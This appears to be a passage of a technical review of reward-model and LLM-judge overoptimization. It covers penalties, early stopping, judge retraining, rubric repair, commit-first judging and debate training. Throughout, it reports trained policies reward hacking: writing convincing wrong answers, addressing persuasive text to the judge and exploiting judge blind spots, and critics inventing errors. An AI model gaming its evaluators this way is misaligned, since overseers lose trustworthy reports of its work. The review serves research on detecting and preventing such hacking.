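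They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test of the larger model was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

Most judges of reasoning score on a fixed scale, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one answer in 1,000 can raise the average by at most 0.001. A sum of step scores has no fixed maximum, and it reached 146 in an example from Gao, Xu and colleagues, so the heavy-tail problem is more relevant to summed scores.

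But a bounded score does not make the penalty reliable. The scores in the invented case never exceed 1, yet a weak penalty leaves almost no sound answers. The judge's error in that case depends on the kind of answer, which violates the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate it too.

### Chi-squared penalties

If exp(score/b) multiplies rare errors too strongly, a developer could use a penalty that rises faster as an answer becomes more probable. For each answer, let the ratio be its new probability divided by its starting probability. KL divergence uses only the logarithm of this ratio, so an answer that becomes 1,000 times more probable counts as only 6.9. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. In one definition, it is the average of ½(ratio − 1)² over the starting policy's answers. The best policy under this penalty has

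ratio = 1 + (score − c)/b

or zero where this is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the score. The table gives the share of sound answers in the invented case.

| b | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| Best value for each penalty | 0.86 | 0.96 |

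The two penalties differ in strength at the same b, so the last row is the fairest comparison. The chi-squared penalty also works over a much wider range of b, although it too eliminates sound answers when b is below 0.002.

But the example favors the chi-squared penalty because sound answers start out common and dangerous ones rare. On a hard problem, the reverse may be true. If sound answers start at 0.01 and score 1.0, while a popular wrong method starts at 0.30 and scores 0.8, the calculation is the same with the labels swapped. At b = 0.02, the KL penalty then raises sound answers to 99.9%, while the chi-squared penalty holds them at 13%. Because it restrains rare answers more strongly, the chi-squared penalty also slows the discovery of good reasoning that the policy seldom produces.

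*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. It replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips the resulting difference. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the new objective can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/b. With R = 1 and b = 0.05, that limit is about 21, compared with exp(R/b), or about 485 million, under a KL penalty.

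In one example, half of the starting policy's answers are acceptable, and two rare answers, one excellent and one bad, do not appear in the training data. A reward function that swaps the rewards of these two answers therefore fits the data as well as the correct one. If each rare answer starts at 5%, b is 0.1 and training selects the wrong function, DPO gives the bad answer a probability of about 94%. The modified method gives it about 26% and the acceptable answer 72%.

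Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that their policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the penalty. The best b depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Their experiments compare the method with DPO on summaries, so they don't show whether it helps with reasoning.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar recommendation through a guarantee about true quality. Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and true quality on the starting policy's answers. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores,

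gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is twice the chi-squared divergence defined above. In the invented case, r is 0.96. For the policy trained with a KL penalty at b = 0.2, the formula guarantees that at least 74% of answers are sound, and the true figure is 83%. At b = 0.02, it guarantees nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties, including on language models, with a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy's gold score was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

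The experiment is much stronger evidence that either penalty prevents a collapse. That is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because the run without a penalty continued past its peak, and stopping it in time might have worked as well as a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty weights by gold score, which developers often cannot measure.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means saving the policy at intervals during training and keeping the version that scores best on a gold standard. The judge's score cannot identify that version because it usually keeps rising. A KL penalty also requires a gold standard, which the developer needs to choose the coefficient b. Early stopping takes less compute, because one run shows how quality changes over training, while each new value of b requires another run.

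Training too long can lose more of the gain than stopping too early. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If their formula for reinforcement learning holds, a run that lasts k times the ideal number of steps keeps a share k(1 − ln k) of the best possible gain. Stopping halfway would keep 85% of that gain, training twice as long as ideal would keep 61%, and training 2.7 times as long would keep none. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. In runs like Zhou's, where accuracy never improved, the best choice is not to train on the judge's score at all.

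The gold standard must also be precise enough to show a peak. Wang's 200 test problems gave a standard error of about 0.034, nearly as large as the biggest gain in held-out accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.33, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,200 problems. Testing every version on the same problems makes comparisons more precise, but the highest of many noisy results still tends to overstate that version's quality, so the developer needs separate problems to measure it.

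### Signals that could replace a gold standard

Without reference answers or expert graders, a developer needs some other sign that quality has peaked. A second judge can miss the peak. Zhou's 14B judge accepted more of the policy's wrong answers as training went on, so its verdicts would have encouraged the developer to continue. Answer length is also unreliable, since it changed in different directions in Zhou's Qwen3 and Gemma runs.

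Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign does not require a judge, and it peaked close to the panel's score. But it works only when there is a rubric, and four runs on medical and science prompts are a small sample.

The gradient norm is a candidate stopping signal for mathematics. In the GSM8K run described above, it rose when hacking began and accuracy collapsed. Training code can calculate it without labels. A developer would still have to decide how large a rise should stop the run, and the norm might not rise for errors in flat regions of the reward.

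A third option is to stop when the gain in quality guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues' formula stops growing. In the invented case, the guaranteed gain is highest at b = 0.13, where 85% of answers are sound, close to the maximum of 86%. Calculating the guaranteed gain requires gold labels only for the starting policy's answers.

In a long run, however, the formula would stop guaranteeing any gain, because its χ² term is at least e^KL − 1 and so grows at least exponentially with KL. For the judge in the invented case, this happens at a KL of about 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at roughly n = 150.

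The estimate of r is a further weakness. Convincing wrong answers make up 1% of the starting policy's output, so a random sample of 100 labeled answers has a 37% chance of containing none. In such a sample, the judge's scores would match soundness perfectly, r would appear to be 1, and the formula would place no limit on training. Having a 95% chance of finding at least one convincing wrong answer requires about 300 labels, or about 30,000 if only one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers is of this kind.

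## Retraining the judge during training

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to outputs that the judge scores accurately. Retraining instead lets the policy move and then corrects the judge on its new outputs. A round has five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current judge for a while.
2. Sample solutions from the trained policy.
3. Label them by a standard the developer trusts more than the judge, such as an answer key or expert graders.
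4. Update the judge on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
5. Train the policy again with the updated judge, either from where it stopped or from the original policy.

Fresh samples matter because training makes the judge's errors common. In the invented example used for KL penalties, a developer needed about 300 labels on the starting policy's output for a 95% chance of finding a convincing wrong answer. After training with a weak penalty (b = 0.05), three labels give the same chance. Labels on the starting policy's output would mostly cover cases the judge already gets right.

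### How often to retrain, and on how many labels

Waiting longer to retrain the judge makes its errors easier to find, but also gives the policy more time to learn them. In the same invented case, convincing wrong answers make up only 8% of the output after gentler training (b = 0.2). Finding one takes about 40 labels, but most of the policy's answers are still sound.

How often to retrain the judge depends on how quickly the policy learns to fool it, which took fewer than 50 steps in Wang's experiments but about 400 in Su's run. A developer could therefore label a small sample of solutions regularly and retrain when the judge's false-positive rate rises. About 50 wrong solutions per sample would be enough to detect a rise like the one Wang saw with the 7B judge, from 16% to 47%. Correcting the judge probably takes many more labels, since Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better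 than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a check that needs no new labels. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized the policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model scored the policy lower. A developer could treat that gap as a signal to collect new labels. But the two models can share errors, as Bai and colleagues point out, so agreement between them does not show that the judge is still accurate.

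### Early work with human labels

Bai and colleagues also retrained their reward models repeatedly. They had found that the models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of training data from answers that good. So they had crowdworkers talk to their best policy and compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's output less varied, they collected answers from several saved versions of the policy at once.

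More rounds also mean more data, so Bai and colleagues ran an experiment with 52-billion-parameter policies that held the amount of data fixed. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. Another learned from the same number, split equally among early models, best-of-n selection and policies from the retraining cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Because the amount of data was the same, the gain came from which answers people had labeled.

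Retraining did not make the reward model fully reliable. The final model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for answers from early models, 70% for best-of-n answers and 67% for answers from the retraining cycle. As the answers improved, the differences between them became harder to judge. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still did not match the reward model's predictions. All of this evidence concerns helpful conversation rather than reasoning.

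*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds of a similar cycle with agents that followed instructions to build towers. It left open how much data to collect and how best to alternate between training and data collection.

### Which choices worked over four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared different ways of running the cycle. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on general instructions for four rounds of 6,000 steps each. In every round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model serving as the gold standard labeled 1,000 new pairs of answers. The judges were reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. Nearly all the results combine eight runs with different random seeds.

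| Choice | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the judge | Pooling the labels from all rounds | Using only the newest labels, or a fixed number drawn from all rounds, beat a single round but not pooling |
| Judge used as the reward | The newest judge | Combining it with earlier judges gave no clear gain at 70 million parameters, but helped more at 160 million |
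| Start of each policy run | The original policy | Continuing from the last policy left the average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero even at high KL divergence for all three ways of choosing labels, as long as the policy restarted from its original version. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

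Pooling may have worked best because it gave the judge more labels. In the fourth round, the judge with pooled labels learned from 4,000 comparisons, while the others learned from 1,000. No run used 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of varied ones. The runs that used only the newest labels are better evidence on whether fresh labels help, because they had 1,000 comparisons in every round and still improved considerably after the first round. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison.

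Continuing from an overoptimized policy probably fails because the policy rarely writes good answers any more. With the weakest KL penalty in the invented case, only one answer in 1,000 is still sound, so even a perfect judge would seldom have one to reward. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This improved average scores in each round, but the most overoptimized runs did not recover, and the results did not match those from restarting with the original policy.

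The cycle may also never settle. Wolf and colleagues call a judge stable if training a policy against it, and then retraining the judge on that policy's answers, gives the same judge again. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable judge under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the judge changes the policy's output only slightly, and Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates it. In the exact solution for a KL penalty, for example, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by 1.65 when the penalty coefficient b is 0.2, but by about 148 when b is 0.02. A stronger penalty may make retraining more stable, though their study did not test that.

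Each new judge in these experiments started from the same pretrained model, so the results do not show whether a developer should restart the judge or keep updating the old one. The gold standard was another reward model, and nobody checked whether the answers were well reasoned.

### Updating the judge at every step

When math problems have known answers, a program can label every solution, so the judge can be retrained much more often. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to update a process reward model at each training step. Its method, PRIME, needs no labels for individual reasoning steps.

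The judge in PRIME is a language model, and it scores each token by comparing its own probability for that token with a reference model's:

token reward = β × ln(judge's probability / reference model's probability)

If β is 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the judge and 0.3 under the reference model earns a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The token rewards add up to a total R for the solution. Training adjusts the judge so that σ(R) is close to 1 for solutions with correct final answers and close to 0 for the rest. The judge therefore learns from whole solutions but can still reward individual tokens. The policy also receives a separate reward for correct answers.

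Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and programming. At each step, the policy generated four solutions to each of 256 problems, giving about 1,000 labeled solutions. Wolf and colleagues' judges received about that many labels once every 6,000 steps.

To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues measured how well judges told correct solutions from wrong ones during training. A frozen judge started out accurate but gradually got worse, while the updated judges improved. In two runs that started with the same pretrained judge, updating it also produced a better policy than keeping it frozen. This is direct evidence that retraining helps in reasoning tasks, although both runs also used an answer key to reward the policy, which would have limited the damage from a bad judge.

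The best results came from a judge that began as a copy of the starting policy, so it initially gave every token a reward of zero. A judge trained beforehand on 500,000 additional solutions did worse, with or without updates. Cui and colleagues suspect that the copied judge did better because it learned only from the policy's own solutions. They also tried updating the judge before it scored each batch instead of afterwards. This made the judge more accurate, but the policy earned about the same reward, so there may be little to gain from updating more than once per step.

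After 240 training steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks with PRIME and 36.9% with rewards for correct answers alone, up from 28.8% before training. The benchmarks check only final answers and program tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. The labels used to update the judge are also based on outcomes, so it can still learn to reward invalid steps that lead to a right answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) says that rewards of this kind need to track the quality of individual steps more faithfully.

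PRIME also depends on having the correct answers, so it suits the tasks where developers least need a judge. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as applicable only to tasks with a binary outcome reward.

### Changing the rubric

With a rubric judge, a developer can change the criteria instead of the judge's weights. Qin and colleagues list DynamicRubric, EvoRubrics and ARCO among methods that adapt the rubric or the evaluator while the policy trains. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the rubric before training starts, using one AI agent to attack it and another to repair it, for up to seven rounds.

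In each round, the attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, if the rubric checks only the name of France's capital, the response might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality check confirms the defect, the repair agent revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now fails a criterion and a review agent approves the change.

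Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, repaired rubrics favored the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. On a set of reasoning questions, repair raised accuracy from 53.7% to 67.1%, slightly below the competing method's 68.1%. Repair hardly changed the number of criteria, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

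It was important for the attacker to write an actual bad response. Average accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad. A concrete bad response lets the judge check whether the rubric misses the defect and whether the revised rubric catches it.

They then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on general requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. GPT-4.1 graded the results, and GPT-4.1-mini had judged the rubrics' criteria, so errors the two models share could have inflated the scores. The experiment also did not track quality against a gold standard during training, so it is only indirect evidence that repaired rubrics reduce overoptimization.

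Repairing a rubric in advance can address only the defects that the attacker finds, whereas retraining the judge addresses those that the policy actually produces. RubricArmor also relies on AI to decide what counts as a defect, and in the main experiments Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as the attacker, the quality check, the repair agent and the review agent. A defect that the model never detects would remain after every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the quality check can end up in the rubric.

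### A judge of mathematical proofs

Proofs are a harder test of retraining because their quality lies in the reasoning and a program can't check an ordinary written proof against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write proofs and a judge, which they call a verifier, to grade them. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

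The judge reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the errors it finds and gives a score. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

provided its output had the required format. This reward has a weakness. If a proof is flawed, the judge can earn full reward by giving the right score while describing an error that does not exist. Lai and colleagues found a similar problem in judges that chose the better answer for a bad reason.

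To correct this, experts also graded the judge's written analyses. Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's grade. The first judge's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it predicted expert scores as accurately as before. But the second judge gave these grades, and the first judge was trained to raise them, so they are a proxy score rather than a gold standard.

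The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own proof. Its reward is

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × M

where P is the judge's score for the proof, S is the policy's own score for it and M is the second judge's grade for the self-assessment. Suppose the judge gives a proof 0. The policy earns 0.24 if it also gives the proof 0 and explains the flaw accurately, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This discourages false claims of success, which had been common before. But if the judge misses a flaw and the self-assessment also calls the proof perfect, the policy can earn the full reward of 1. The self-assessment cannot correct an error that the judge does not see.

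Correcting those errors requires retraining the judge. In each round, Shao and colleagues first trained the judge, then started the policy from the judge's weights. From the second round on, the judge started from a model that combined the previous round's grading and proof-writing abilities. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that restarting from the original policy worked best, but neither study tested the other's setting.

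As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and human labeling took longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several AI analyses of each proof to speed up their work, then automated the labels:

1. The judge analyzes each new proof n times.
2. The second judge checks each analysis that reports an error m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
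4. If no analysis reports a confirmed error, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds.

### When an AI supplies the labels

The main objection to retraining is that a judge can only become as good as its labels. Human labels are most expensive where reasoning is hardest to check. If an AI supplies the labels instead, the judge learns to accept whatever that AI accepts. Liu and colleagues' final policies fooled gpt-oss-120b, so judges retrained on its grades would have learned to reward the same manipulation.

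The choice of labeling model can greatly affect the labels. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of three checkers, the strictest flagged 34 of 45 responses as dishonest, including all 15 that the most lenient flagged. If the strictest checker was right, a judge trained on the most lenient one's labels would learn to accept 19 dishonest responses. But the comparison cannot establish which checker was right, because all three used the same lists of permitted and prohibited claims.

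Shao and colleagues give two reasons why AI labels can still improve a judge. Confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and repeated attempts find errors that a single attempt misses. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding an error, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. Training on labels based on many analyses can therefore help the judge catch in one attempt errors that it previously caught only occasionally.

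Repeating the analysis does not help with a flaw that the judge never detects. All 64 analyses would miss it, the second judge would have no error report to check, and the procedure would label the proof 1. Retraining would make the judge more likely to accept such flaws, and the policy would earn full reward for proofs that contain them. Estimating how common these flaws are requires evidence, but Shao and colleagues report only that quality checks found good agreement with experts, without giving a figure.

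The strongest evidence that the labels were good enough is experts' grades of the final system's proofs. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This grading is close to the expert check of reasoning that most studies of judge rewards lack.

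These results are more convincing because the system selected its proofs heavily on the judge's score, which should favor proofs that the judge overrates. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs, had the judge analyze each one 64 times and refined the highest-scoring ones for up to 16 rounds. Most of the selected proofs still satisfied the experts.

The results still do not isolate the effect of retraining. Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen judge, and they do not compare the judge's scores with experts' scores from round to round. The three competitions contain only 24 problems in total. Some of their other tests, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the final judge as the gold standard. This favors their policy, because it trained against earlier versions of that judge.

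Formal proof software such as Lean can label proofs without these blind spots, because it checks every step mechanically. But it accepts only proofs written in a formal language, and most reasoning outside mathematics cannot be translated into one. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

When people have to supply the trusted labels, developers can be more selective about which proofs those people check. The automated procedure sends experts the proofs on which the analyses disagree, but unnoticed flaws are in the proofs labeled 1. In each round, experts could check a random sample of about 300 proofs labeled 1, which would probably reveal a flaw present in 1% of such proofs.

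## Judges that solve the problem first or hear a critic

Retraining a judge requires labels that are better than the judge's own verdicts. Two other remedies keep the judge frozen and change how it reaches a verdict. One has the judge solve the problem itself, then compare its answer with the policy's. The other shows the judge a critique of the solution, written by a model that is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution.

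### Committing to an answer first

In Zhou's experiments, telling the judge to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain did not help much. After the GSM8K policy had learned to write convincing wrong answers, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of them under these instructions. The judge had the policy's solution in its prompt while it worked on the problem.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing, and accepted a solution only if the two final answers matched. Under this commit-first rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could still see the policy's solution. The policy got roughly 90 of the 128 test problems wrong, so 1.2% is about one answer. A Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted 3.5% under the same rule.

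Zhou credits the order of the steps, but the rule for accepting a solution changed too. An ordinary judge can work out 41 for the pictures problem and still give a high score to a solution whose answer is 31. A rule that requires the two answers to match rejects that solution, however persuasive it is.

In blind solving, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's solution. On all 1,319 test problems, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers, both before and after the policy's training, and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou also used blind verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, whereas the false-positive rate had risen steeply in training with ordinary verdicts. In three runs with a Gemma-3-12B policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%.

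However, the policies trained on blind verdicts did not become more accurate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's written reasoning. A blind judge this accurate is like an answer key with 7% of its entries wrong, but developers usually need a judge for problems where they have neither such a key nor a model that could write one.

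### Why the judge's own errors set the limit

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is t, the policy's answer is a, and the judge's own answer is s.

1. The judge accepts the solution only if s = a.
2. If the policy's answer is wrong, then a ≠ t.
3. So whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer, s ≠ t, which means the judge's own answer is wrong too.

The judge therefore cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes:

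FPR ≤ 1 − J

where J is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong.

Independence matters because a developer has to measure J. If the policy's solution cannot influence the judge's answer, the developer can measure J by having the judge solve the problems alone. If the solution can influence the answer, it may lead the judge into mistakes it would not make alone, and the measured value of J is then too high. Blind solving rules out this influence, while commit-first judging only makes it less likely.

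In Zhou's experiment, the judge was wrong on 7% of all problems and the policy on about 80%. Even if all the judge's mistakes fell on problems the policy also missed, the judge's error rate on those problems would be 0.07/0.8, or about 9%. The measured false-positive rate was much lower because the judge's wrong answers seldom matched the policy's.

The limit on how many wrong answers the judge accepts can be much looser for a better policy. Suppose the policy solves 80% of problems, and the judge solves 99% of those and 93% of all problems. The judge then solves only 69% of the problems the policy misses, so it could accept up to 31% of the policy's wrong answers. A developer who relied on the judge's overall accuracy would expect at most 7%.

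By the same reasoning, if the policy has accuracy A and the judge has accuracy J, the judge-truth gap is at most (1 − A)(1 − J), the share of problems they both get wrong. In Zhou's setting that is at most 0.07, compared with a ceiling of about 0.80 for a judge that scores the solution directly.

Training can still push the false-positive rate up to this limit, because a policy earns reward for reproducing the judge's mistakes. If the policy and judge are versions of the same model, they may share many mistakes from the start.

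### When the judge's answer is wrong

Gozel (2026) tested this in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, using repeated best-of-n selection on four small Python tasks. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring ones became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from tests that the selection process could use, and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

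Two of the tasks were too easy to show any effect. For the other two, the table shows how many of 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test. Each cell shows two runs.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the durations task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input, so selection favored programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed only 67% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's program. In the other run, the pass rate recovered to 96%.

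Gozel recommends having the judge solve sample tasks before using this method, and grading its answers with tests it has not seen. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the durations task in three attempts each, which is consistent with the method's failure on that task. But Opus solved the intervals task only once in three attempts, so the check would have given little reason to expect the perfect result in the table. Haiku solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 faulty programs out of 96. This supports testing judges on the task itself instead of assuming that the larger model is safer, though the evidence comes from a single task.

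Zhou found a similar limit when Qwen3 judges chose among 16 programs per problem. Committing to a solution first reduced the judge-truth gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8B judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou concludes that the method helps every larger judge, but compares both methods only at these two sizes. Programs are also harder to match than numbers because two correct programs can differ on every line. The judge therefore has to decide whether they are equivalent, and the bound no longer strictly applies.

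Few developers seem to use the method so far. Gozel examined the default judges in eight evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 relevant configurations made the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine had it work step by step with the solution in view, the approach that left the false-positive rate at 71.9% in Zhou's tests.

### Training against a critic

A critic could help where the judge cannot solve the problem, because following an argument about one mistake may be easier than finding the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on problems like those in the AIME competition, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own.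 The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Each training example had four steps:

1. The policy wrote a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, wrote a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct.
4. The solution earned the share of votes in its favor, r, and the critique earned 1 − r.

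If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solution earned a reward of 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. Both rewards updated the same weights. The baseline left out the critique, and a comparison run replaced the judge with the correct answers. In the other runs, the correct answers were only the gold standard.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

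MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If training then leads it to accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.20, although its accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%.

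MCC can fall without hacking. If the judge kept its original error rates but 90 of the 100 solutions were correct, its MCC would fall to 0.49. Researchers therefore need to check accuracy as well. Both measures fell in the baseline runs.

### What the critic changed

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the policy's accuracy peaked, then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak as training continued. The table gives peak accuracy on held-out problems.

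| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with critic | 0.747 |
| Correct answers | 0.773 |

The critic recovered 0.021 of the 0.047 difference between the judge alone and the correct answers, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the sustained accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop.

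In the baseline, the policy increasingly wrote persuasive text addressed to the judge instead of sound mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the late solutions did not show the same tactics, though they still took unjustified shortcuts. The judge also continued to check the steps.

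Some of the benefit may come from the debate runs applying less optimization pressure per step, which could have delayed hacking even if the critiques were useless. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. A baseline run with the same learning rate and number of solution updates would help separate the effect of weaker optimization from that of the critiques.

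The policy earned much more reward on training problems than on held-out ones when it was rewarded for correct answers, but the gap was much smaller when a judge gave the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, whereas a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any problem. If so, a policy that hacks the judge would also get high judge scores on held-out problems, and a developer who checks those scores would be falsely reassured.

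### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Hacking then began sooner. A critic slowed it, and letting the policy answer the critique slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a critic. A rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, whose performance was already holding up.

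This is tentative evidence that a stronger policy can partly make up for a weak judge. But adding a third turn also reduces the share of training devoted to solutions, so the rebuttal runs have the same confound. The arguments were also poor, with critics often inventing errors and rebuttals relying on emphasis and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when it was given a rebuttal.

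The policy could recognize errors better than it could explain them to the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. It improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The judge may have given too noisy a signal or seldom changed its verdict.

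The critic's reward mattered more than its instructions. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and another to argue against every solution, but training produced the same adversarial behavior with both. The reward also outweighed instructions for the policy to write convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower in those runs but reached a similar peak.

### Variations that failed

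Three changes that might seem helpful made the results worse.

- Pairwise judging showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy hacked this judge faster than the baseline judge, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.
- Step-by-step formatting asked the policy for short, numbered steps that would be easy to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format interfered with the policy's reasoning.
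- Critics without a word limit wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs.

The third failure is the most serious because it means the critic can hack the judge too. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless the developer restricts the players. A word limit prevented it in their experiments, but such a limit keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. A limit that works for one judge also may not work for another.

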